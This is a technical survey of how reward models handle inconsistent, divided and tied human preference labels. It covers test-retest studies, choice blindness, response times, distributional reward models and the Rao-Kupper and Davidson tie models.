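Liu, Wang and colleagues use a single δ for every pair and expect it to be small. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful rater's two labels differ 39% of the time at a margin of 1 and 3.5% of the time at a margin of 4. The paper's lower bound on the error in estimating η from n duplicates is proportional to 1/((1 − δ)√n). For the same bound, a developer needs about 19 times as many duplicates at a margin of 1 as at a margin of 4.

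Liu, Wang and colleagues say duplicates have the advantage that their performance doesn't depend on how close the pairs are, but this holds only if close calls don't cause reversals. In discussing expert checks, they acknowledge that careful and careless annotators produce similar labels when most comparisons are close. In three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator. Developers can better catch careless raters by duplicating obvious pairs.

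### Repeats after three days

Preference data rarely includes repeat judgments of the same pair by the same rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, includes a small set. Its participants chose between two chatbot responses to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden.

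They preferred the same response again in 51 cases (68.0%). The rates mentioned earlier, 58.6% for "slightly better" (17 of 29) and 73.9% for "much better" (34 of 46), come from these repeats. The sample is too small to establish that the two rates differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −7 to +37 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the answers come from only ten people.

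The 12 strong preferences that were not repeated are harder to explain. If all 46 pairs were obvious and the flip rate were 5%, only about 4 preferences would not be repeated. Errors alone would explain all 12 only if the flip rate were 15%. With no errors, a typical margin of 1.7 would give the same result, but that is small for pairs rated "much better". Some of the 12 may not be full reversals, though. The scale included "about the same", and a switch to that answer would also count as not repeating the preference. In the main data, 18% of the judgments were ties.

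The researchers built their reward model from only the "much better" pairs, 291 of 673 stated preferences, because they judged slight preferences too inconsistent. Twenty-nine repeats are little evidence for discarding more than half of the preferences. Even if the true agreement rate is 58.6%, a slight preference would match the rater's more frequent choice about 71% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can use such labels, although each is weak evidence.

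There is little other evidence on repeated judgments. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports a self-agreement of 0.73 for binary preferences after one week, but gives few details. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Each rater's scores were highly stable, but different raters agreed only modestly on overall similarity (Krippendorff's α = 0.373). Stable differences between raters would produce this pattern, although it may be easier to judge similarity consistently than to choose a favourite consistently.

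### Similar prompts as a substitute for repeats

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the person has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels used to train AI systems are also non-attitudes.

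Widely used preference datasets rarely show a rater the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same person had rated. They used two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers measured similarity with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and set a minimum of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, on a scale where 1 is identical. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. By this rule, 19.9% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

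The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs, which supply 392 of the comparisons, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The 17% is more informative, because a gap that wide between equivalent requests is hard to explain by small differences in wording. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but a single rating mistake would produce the same result.

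The PRISM figures don't fit together well. The average difference across all 683 comparisons is 23.7 points. If four fifths differ by less than 15 points, the rest must differ by at least 58.5 points on average. But 44 of the inconsistent cases are exact repeats of the same prompt and response, which differ by 35 points on average.

Those 44 exact repeats are the closest thing in the paper to a test–retest study, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them from ratings they had already found inconsistent, so the repeats can't measure how often people are consistent. The researchers attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences that the rater constructed on the spot, 4 to failures of the rating task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. They report that the type of content strongly predicted the cause, and that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude. This follows from their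 definitions, which separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives any basis for a preference.

A rater's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That person may have had no view about greetings, or may have used the scale differently each time. Comparing two responses cancels out changes in how a rater uses the scale. A rater who gives two responses 80 and 70 one day and 60 and 50 the next counts as inconsistent on both under the 15-point rule, but prefers the same response each time.

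When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge prompts more permissively, so their inconsistency isn't just random noise.

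Part of this may come from the limits of the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by the 15-point rule, so a consistency filter favours people who see most prompts as very harmful. The filter would then remove people whose standards are stable but more lenient, along with people who answer erratically. Removing annotators at random would also change the verdict on some prompts where opinion is nearly even, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with the rate for random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

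### Weak preferences and absent ones

Their theoretical claim is that random-utility models, which include the Bradley–Terry model, do not separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, where a person's choices vary without any underlying preference. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

With enough repeated judgments of the same pair, the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish a rater who has a preference from one who has none and answers at random. A rater who chooses A 75% of the time has a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, while the random rater has a margin of 0. About 30 judgments of the pair would usually be enough to tell them apart. If there are many pairs but only two judgments of each, test–retest agreement is 62.5% for the first kind of rater and 50% for the second.

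Their claim is stronger when each rater gives only one label. If 46% of raters firmly prefer A and the other 54% have no opinion and choose at random, 73% of the labels favour A, the same share as if every rater mildly preferred A with a margin of 1. A second label from each rater can separate the two cases, because the expected test–retest agreement is 73% in the mixed group and 61% if everyone has the same mild preference.

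Repeated judgments can't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one who has read both responses closely and found them equal, because both choose at random and have a margin of zero. The difference doesn't matter for fitting a reward, since neither rater's label indicates which response is better. It does matter for collecting data, because clearer instructions or more expertise might give the first rater a preference, while the second has already done what the task requires.

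Raters who have no opinion may still answer by habit rather than at random. If they habitually choose the longer response, the Bradley–Terry model will learn a reward for length. These raters will also look very consistent when they repeat a comparison, even if the responses swap positions. High test–retest agreement therefore rules out frequent slips and random answers, but doesn't prove that a rater has considered the content.

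### Failing to notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a response they rejected is presented as their choice. It adapted a method from psychology in which people choose between two faces and then explain their choice while looking at the face they rejected. Most people in the face experiments don't notice the swap. In the adapted version, 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a justification. On four pairs per participant, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's selection.

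Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went undetected. For 39 of the 50 participants, all four swaps did. The justifications were more mixed:

| Justification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

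A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the wrong response was on the page. In over a third of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they remembered something about it even though they didn't object. Wu also found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants, and nine people who had never objected could later describe the swap. The 91% therefore measures failure to report the swap, and the rate of failing to notice it at all is probably lower.

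Neither rate measures how often participants choose inconsistently, because each participant chose before the swap and nobody asked them to choose again. To notice the swap, a participant has to remember which text they picked while looking at only one of them. Someone with a bad memory for wording could miss every swap and still prefer the same response each time they read both. Wu lists test–retest stability as a subject for future work.

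Some label errors occur because software stores the wrong response. The result suggests that asking the rater to confirm the recorded choice is unlikely to catch such an error, at least when the confirmation screen shows only that response.

### Response times

Repeats use up labelling time, so researchers have looked for signs of a close call in a single judgment, such as how long the rater takes. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, working paper 2018, journal article 2021) brings together two patterns from psychology and economics. As two options get closer in value, people choose less consistently and take longer. This holds for judgments with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours.

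Even if 73% of choices favour A, B may still have the higher average utility, because the 73% might reflect slight preferences for A and the other 27% strong preferences for B. Response times can rule this out, since strong preferences produce quick answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise, that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if at least as many A answers as B answers have come in at every cut-off time.

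For preference data, this suggests that when a rater disagrees with the others, a slow answer is a sign of a close call and a quick answer is a sign of a strong opposite preference. A misplaced click can also be quick, so response time alone won't distinguish mistakes from real preferences, though having the same rater judge the pair again would.

The test needs many timed answers to the same pair, which reward-modelling data seldom have. Later methods therefore assume a specific process, the drift-diffusion model, which both *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) use. A rater's impression wanders at random while drifting towards the better response at a speed equal to the margin, and the rater answers when it reaches a threshold on either side. With the thresholds at ±1/2, as in the 2026 paper, the choices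 follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the average decision time is

$$E[t] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

| Reward margin Δ | Average time, relative to an exact tie | Minority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 27% |
| 2 | 76% | 12% |
| 4 | 48% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 0.03% |

Response times barely distinguish a tie from a margin of 1. They are much more useful on obvious pairs, where they keep falling as the margin grows, even after the labels are nearly unanimous and no longer indicate its size. In this model, majority and minority answers to the same pair take equally long on average, so a slow answer suggests that the pair is close, but not that the rater gave the minority answer.

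Annotation times include time spent reading, checking facts and being interrupted. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to allow for this by comparing times only within one annotator's work and among texts of similar length. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 crowdworkers, response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate strength, judge several categories and give reasons.

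*Tracing How Annotators Think* used a simpler task and a finer measure. Its 300 participants uncovered blurred text with the mouse as they read, which let the researchers estimate the time spent on each word. Agreement among the three people who judged each pair was lower when reading times were longer. Either close calls or confusing text that some raters misunderstood would produce this result.

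### Models that split up the sources

Statistical models can also use repeated judgments to estimate several sources of disagreement together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from survey research and psychological testing. In this model, whether a label is correct depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and situational noise such as tiredness or distraction. An extended version allows the correct answer to differ between annotators. Close calls would mostly appear as item difficulty, tastes as differences between annotators, and slips as situational noise.

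The test used VariErr, a dataset of 500 items where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four people labelled the items and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. VariErr is relevant here, although it is not a preference task, because few datasets have the same people return to the same items.

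When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds) than between annotators (0.30) or between the two rounds (0.22). The fitted error rate was about 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. Much of that difference results from the method, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.

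A label was then counted as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, which comes close to the definition of a label error. The fitted error rate for a typical annotator was about 7%. Ambiguous items now had fewer errors, with the odds about a third lower. Close calls explain this well, because a rater who chose one of two defensible answers might choose the other on a repeat but still accept the original on review. A rater who slipped would probably choose differently on the repeat and also reject the original on review.

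Under this definition, annotators differed far more (1.19) than items did (0.05). Chew and colleagues take this as a sign of stable individual tendencies, and conclude that disagreement in VariErr comes largely from the annotators rather than from difficult items. These tendencies may reflect how strictly annotators review labels rather than how carelessly they assign them. When the researchers modelled everyone's reviews of everyone's labels, reviewers differed widely in how readily they accepted a label (1.08), but whose label it was made little difference (0.13). All of these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

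A similar review could measure label errors in preference data more directly than asking raters to judge the same pair twice, because repeated judgments can also differ on close calls. Wu's participants rarely objected to a choice that wasn't theirs, so reviewers would need to see both responses again. Hiding who gave each label, as VariErr did, would also keep raters from defending an answer just because it was their own.

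## Disagreement between raters with strong and opposite preferences

An even vote need not mean that two responses are nearly equal. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A with a margin of +3, and the other 40% prefer B just as strongly, with a margin of −3. Each group picks its favourite about 95% of the time, so the share of labels for A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.59$$

A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward fits this share with a margin of 0.37, which looks like a close call even though no rater finds the pair close. Raising the raters' margins to ±6 only increases the fitted margin to 0.40, and it can never exceed ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

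It makes little difference which response the trained model gives if the pair really is a close call, but if the raters are divided, 40% of them get an answer they strongly dislike whenever the model gives A. A third response might suit both groups, or the model could ask what kind of answer the user wants, but a developer who sees only a margin of 0.37 has no reason to look for either solution.

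A flip model also fits these labels. If everyone preferred A by a margin of 3 and 40% of labels were flipped, the share for A would be the same 59%. A developer who applied rDPO with that flip rate would get a margin of 3 in favour of A, and the reward would no longer reflect the minority's preference.

### Data that can tell the two apart

| Measurement | Close call (everyone at 0.37) | Divided raters (60% at +3, 40% at −3) |
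|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for A | 59% | 59% |
| Two raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| One rater gives the same label twice | 52% | 91% |
| One rater takes the same side on a second pair with the same contrast | 52% | 91% |
| Usual preference strength | Slight | Strong, on both sides |

The most direct way to separate the two cases is to have the same rater judge the same pair more than once, but few datasets include such repeats. If the dataset records who gave each label, similar pairs can substitute for repeats, because a rater who picks the shorter answer in one pair will probably pick the shorter answer in others. This works even with one label per pair, as long as each rater judges many pairs.

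Rater identities are less useful when all of a person's labels come from one sitting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may judge differently under different annotation conditions. A rater who favours short answers one afternoon because they are tired would seem to have a lasting preference for them, unless the labels were spread over several days.

*MixDPO* (2026), which models variation in preference strength, compares how visible rater differences are in three datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators, with demographic details and value profiles, and Community Alignment has 3,196. Anthropic's HH data lacks this information, and the paper uses it as a "relatively preference homogeneous control case". The paper applies this description only to observable variation. HH raters may differ as much as anyone else, but the dataset lacks the records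 needed to show it.

Strength ratings are the easiest of these clues to collect but the least reliable, because participants in the small three-day study did not always repeat even a "much better" preference.

### Diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs that divided raters in two datasets whose publishers had previously released only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, who chose a response or called a tie and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people, who scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement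 pairs that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out, so these data avoid the filtering problem in HelpSteer3.

A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters expressed significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which is 28% and about 62% of the diverging pairs. Only these pairs resemble the 60/40 example. In the other diverging pairs, the significant preferences were all on one side.

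To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
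| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: one refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares in each column add up to about 160%. The examples make many of the disagreements easy to understand. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, and one response described such a server while the other imitated its command prompt.

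### How much of this disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors. Their evidence is that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. This doesn't rule out errors, because a rater can click the wrong button on a pair whose responses also differ in length.

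None of the ten categories covers a slip by the rater. The "errors" category is for hallucinations and other faults in the responses. Its example is a question about finding a generator of a group, which one response answers with the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes. A rater who prefers that response may not know the mathematics, may have skimmed the response, or may have noticed the fault but cared more about something else. Only skimming would make the label an error in the sense used here.

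Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) misread this category in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, citing the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements "should be attributed to pure annotation error". The study's figures of 14% and 24% are the shares of pairs in which a faulty response contributed to the disagreement. It did not measure annotation error. The mistake is understandable because the abstract of the workshop version of *Diverging Preferences* called the category "Genuine Errors", and the final paper contrasts its findings with annotator error.

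The researchers categorized only diverging pairs, but a comparison group of pairs with high agreement would have helped. Language models often produce two answers of different lengths, and raters may agree about most of those pairs. If verbosity differed just as often in the comparison group, it would explain little of the disagreement.

The study also provides little evidence about close calls, because its definition excludes the pairs most likely to be close. Some close calls must remain, though, because one "significantly better" vote is enough to keep a pair in. If four careful raters share one reward and the reward margin is 2, at least one dissents on 40% of pairs, so a diverging share of 39% does not by itself show that tastes differ.

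Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of real disagreement, but labeling errors can produce them too. If all four raters strongly preferred the same response on every pair, a flip rate of 2.9% would put strong votes on both sides of 11% of pairs. Real raters agree much less than that, so errors probably account for only part of the 11%. Counting the votes on each side would help distinguish errors from differences in taste. On obvious pairs, a flip rate of 5% produces about 13 times as many three-to-one splits as two-to-two splits, while an even division of tastes produces only a third more three-to-one splits than two-to-two splits.

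In HelpSteer2, strong and opposite preferences may also come from noisy ratings of a close pair, because each preference is the difference between two ratings. Suppose two responses both deserve a 3, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. About 11% of such pairs would show significant preferences in both directions with three raters, and about 19% with four.

Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement isn't due to carelessness. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators who read less of a response did not disagree more. Zhang and colleagues trained models that could predict from the text, somewhat better than chance, which pairs would divide raters. Random slips would not be predictable in this way, although disagreements over close calls or confusing texts could be.

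### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average gap between the two predicted ratings for a model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, and how often a language model acting as judge named a winner instead of a tie:

| Type of pair | Predicted rating gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
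|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement on a preference | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| High agreement on a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging, all | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, significant on both sides | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Across all diverging pairs, the gap was 1.22, halfway between the figures for agreed preferences and agreed ties, so the researchers overstate the result when they describe it as similar to the gap for high-agreement preferences. But the gap was wider when raters had strong and opposite preferences, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. One likely reason is that responses that divide people differ in some obvious way, such as length, and the network has learned which kind raters usually prefer.

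Merging labels by majority vote makes this worse. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for one trained on every label. On pairs that raters agreed were ties, the averages were 66% and 58%. But even with training on every label, small margins were still not a useful sign that raters' preferences diverged.

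### Models with a mean and a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response. In the Gaussian version, each response has a mean reward μ and a spread s, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for every response. A close call should have nearly equal means and small spreads, while a response that some people love and others hate should have a large one.

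We can learn only the ratio inside the brackets from binary labels. A difference of 1 between the means with a combined spread of 2 gives A 69% of the labels, and so does a difference of 3 with a combined spread of 6. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number does not change any preference probability.

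A single multiplier shared by all prompts would just set the unit of reward. But raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts, and the labels alone can't show whether one prompt divides people more than another. Even within a prompt, comparing the spreads of different responses takes at least four responses, all compared with one another. With three, there are three vote shares and four unknowns. Most preference data have two responses per prompt, so a learned spread depends heavily on how the network generalizes between similar texts.

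Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training on preference strength. Their model treats a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed cut-offs set the unit of reward. If two responses have equal mean rewards and the combined spread is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. With a combined spread of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half of them for each response. Binary labels would split evenly in both cases.

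The researchers tested the models using AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
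| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, binary labels | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, strength labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

With strength labels, the mean-and-spread model detected some divided pairs without losing accuracy. Its AUROC of 0.615 is still low, partly because four votes are a rough test of whether a pair is divisive. In the 60/40 example, all four raters would agree on 15% of pairs. The test also compares divided pairs with pairs the raters agreed on, so it doesn't show how well the spread separates divided pairs from close calls.

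The rating model was more informative on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Zhang and colleagues used the model to rank the prompts by how divisive the answers were, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and people can hold firm and opposite views on whether to refuse. In 8 of the 50, the task was underspecified.

A spread doesn't show whether raters differ from one another or each rater varies from day to day. A bell curve also fits divided raters poorly, because it has one peak and their preferences form two. In the 60/40 example, no raters are within one unit of indifference, but a bell curve with the same mean and spread would put 26% of them there.

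### What anchors add

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels for each response, which they call anchors. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold and the other whether it is above a high one. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and +1, and 84% of judgments put a response above the low one and 50% put it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 2. If only 69% put it above the low threshold and the other share stays at 50%, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 4. The two shares are enough to calculate the mean and the spread, and a simulation confirmed that the method recovers both.

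The proof assumes that the anchor labels come from the same distribution of judgments as the preferences. This was true in the simulation, but in the experiments on real data the labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, with one score per response. A single score contains no information about how much people disagree. If the network learned to predict the scores perfectly, the anchors would push the spread towards zero, even for a response that raters disagree about. The learned spread may therefore partly measure how hard the scores are to predict.

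These are the accuracies for models trained from Llama-3.2-3B. RewardBench consists of pairs with a designated better response, and PPE-P of human preferences.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
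| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model did no better overall than Bradley–Terry, as the problem with binary labels would suggest. Anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by 4 to 9 points over Bradley–Terry with vote shares. On human preferences, accuracy rose by half a point with HelpSteer3 and fell by about a point with MultiPref. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the judgment of a stronger model, which the other methods did not have. A Bradley–Terry model given the same anchor scores would be a fairer comparison.

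Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to select responses and for reinforcement learning, and they measured response quality with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. The anchored models selected better responses than the others. Selection improved further when the researchers chose by a low quantile of the reward, which penalizes a large spread. During reinforcement learning, quality soon fell with the unanchored Gaussian model and with majority labels, but stayed stable with the anchored models. These results are useful to a developer, but a single reward model's score can't show whether people with minority tastes were better served. The researchers had also dropped evenly split pairs from the training data, which removed many of the pairs that divided raters most.

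### Keeping disagreement or setting one standard

Research on language data has moved towards keeping disagreement between annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces this change through earlier studies, including one by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as more people give ratings. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which 100 annotators judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances. Eighty-two said that it does, 17 were neutral, and one saw a contradiction. The lone annotator may have made a mistake, but the 17 neutral labels probably reflect a different reading of "technological advances", which a majority vote would lose.

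Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preserving such variation is an end in itself because it reflects the plurality of human values. They ask developers to publish individual labels and to recruit annotators who represent the people affected. Recruitment matters because contractors may split 60/40 on a comparison when users would not. Xu and colleagues also distinguish ties from disagreement, since raters who all call a tie agree with one another.

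When raters disagree about style, the practical argument for adapting a model to each user is strong even without the moral one. If a user's taste is known, the model can follow it, so nobody needs to decide whether long or short answers are better for everyone.

The case for a single standard is strongest where a task has a correct answer. Suppose 60% of raters recognize a correct proof and the other 40% prefer a fluent but wrong one, with the same margins of ±3. The pooled margin is again 0.37. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, the trained policy will give the wrong proof about a third of the time. Keeping the minority's judgments would preserve their mistake. A majority vote also fails when most raters miss the error, so these pairs need an expert or an automatic check.

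Some decisions need one rule even though no answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often want a consistent policy on when to refuse a request or ask for clarification. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which has to issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions. A developer can likewise train on the chosen rule and keep the individual labels as a record of how many raters disagreed with it and how strongly.

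## Ties and graded answers

Many preference datasets give raters no way to say that two responses are equally good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) omitted that option so that raters would look harder for small differences instead of staying neutral. Raters had to call one response slightly better, better or much better, unless both were so bad that choosing between them would be pointless. For those pairs, they could select "Neither response is valid".

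Under these rules, a rater who reads both responses carefully and finds them equal still has to name a winner. The label doesn't reflect a preference, but it isn't a label error, because the rater made no mistake and would accept the opposite label just as readily on review. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of zero means an even split, so forced answers to such pairs average out to the right margin.

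Choices between nearly equal responses average out only if raters have no habit that biases them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. Most of this gap (3.7 of the 5.1 points) came from pairs where the overall preference was slight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response a rater reads last makes a stronger impression. If the second explanation is right, some raters who had no preference between the responses chose by position.

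### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

If raters can declare a tie, the model needs a probability for that answer. Rao and Kupper proposed a solution in 1967. They supposed that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold α, and declares a tie when the difference they feel falls short of it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Papers usually give the threshold as ν = e^α, so when ν = 1 there are no ties and the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

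Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to stay at e^Δ, as in the Bradley–Terry model, whether or not ties are possible. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). Together these give

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

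Here ν = 0 means no ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO. They assumed that two equal responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. With those values, the probabilities are:

| Reward margin Δ | Model | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
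| 0 | Rao–Kupper | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | Davidson | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 71.1% | 4.3% | 24.6% |
| 2 | Davidson | 53.4% | 7.2% | 39.3% |

The models agree when the margin is zero but differ at wider margins. At a margin of 2, the odds of A winning rather than B are 7.4 to 1 in Davidson's model and 16.5 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's, because in Rao and Kupper's model a rater has to perceive a fairly large difference in B's favor before choosing B. At a margin of 6, Davidson's model predicts 9% ties, while the Rao–Kupper model predicts less than 1%. A developer who has tie labels on pairs with a clearly better response could therefore check which model fits better.

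With ν = 1, Davidson's formula also describes a rater who judges the pair twice, independently, with half the margin each time, and declares a tie if the two judgments differ.

### Forced choices below the threshold

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the Rao–Kupper model to ask what happens when raters who would have declared a tie have to choose. They assume that these raters pick at random. If a developer then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the forced choices, the fitted margin is

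$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

When ν = 3, true margins of 1, 2 and 4 are fitted as 0.77, 1.61 and 3.51. The fitted margin is always too small, but never by more than ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 when ν = 3.

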